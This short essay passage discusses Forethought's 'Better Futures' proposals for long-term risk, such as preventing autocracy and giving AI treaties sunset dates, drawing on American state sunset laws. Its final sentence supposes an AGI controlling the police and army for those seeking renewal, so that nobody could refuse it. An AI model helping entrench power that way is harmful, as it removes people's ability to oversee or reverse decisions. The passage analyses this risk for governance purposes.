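Forethought's *Better Futures* suggests, among other measures for the longest-term risk, preventing autocracy and making commitments explicitly temporary. A treaty about AI might, for example, expire after twenty years unless its members renewed it. Most agencies survived their reviews under American states' sunset laws, so an expiry date does not make renewal unlikely, but it does force a decision. Legislators in those states were free to refuse renewal, whereas if an AGI already controlled the police and the army on behalf of the people who wanted renewal, nobody else could refuse it.
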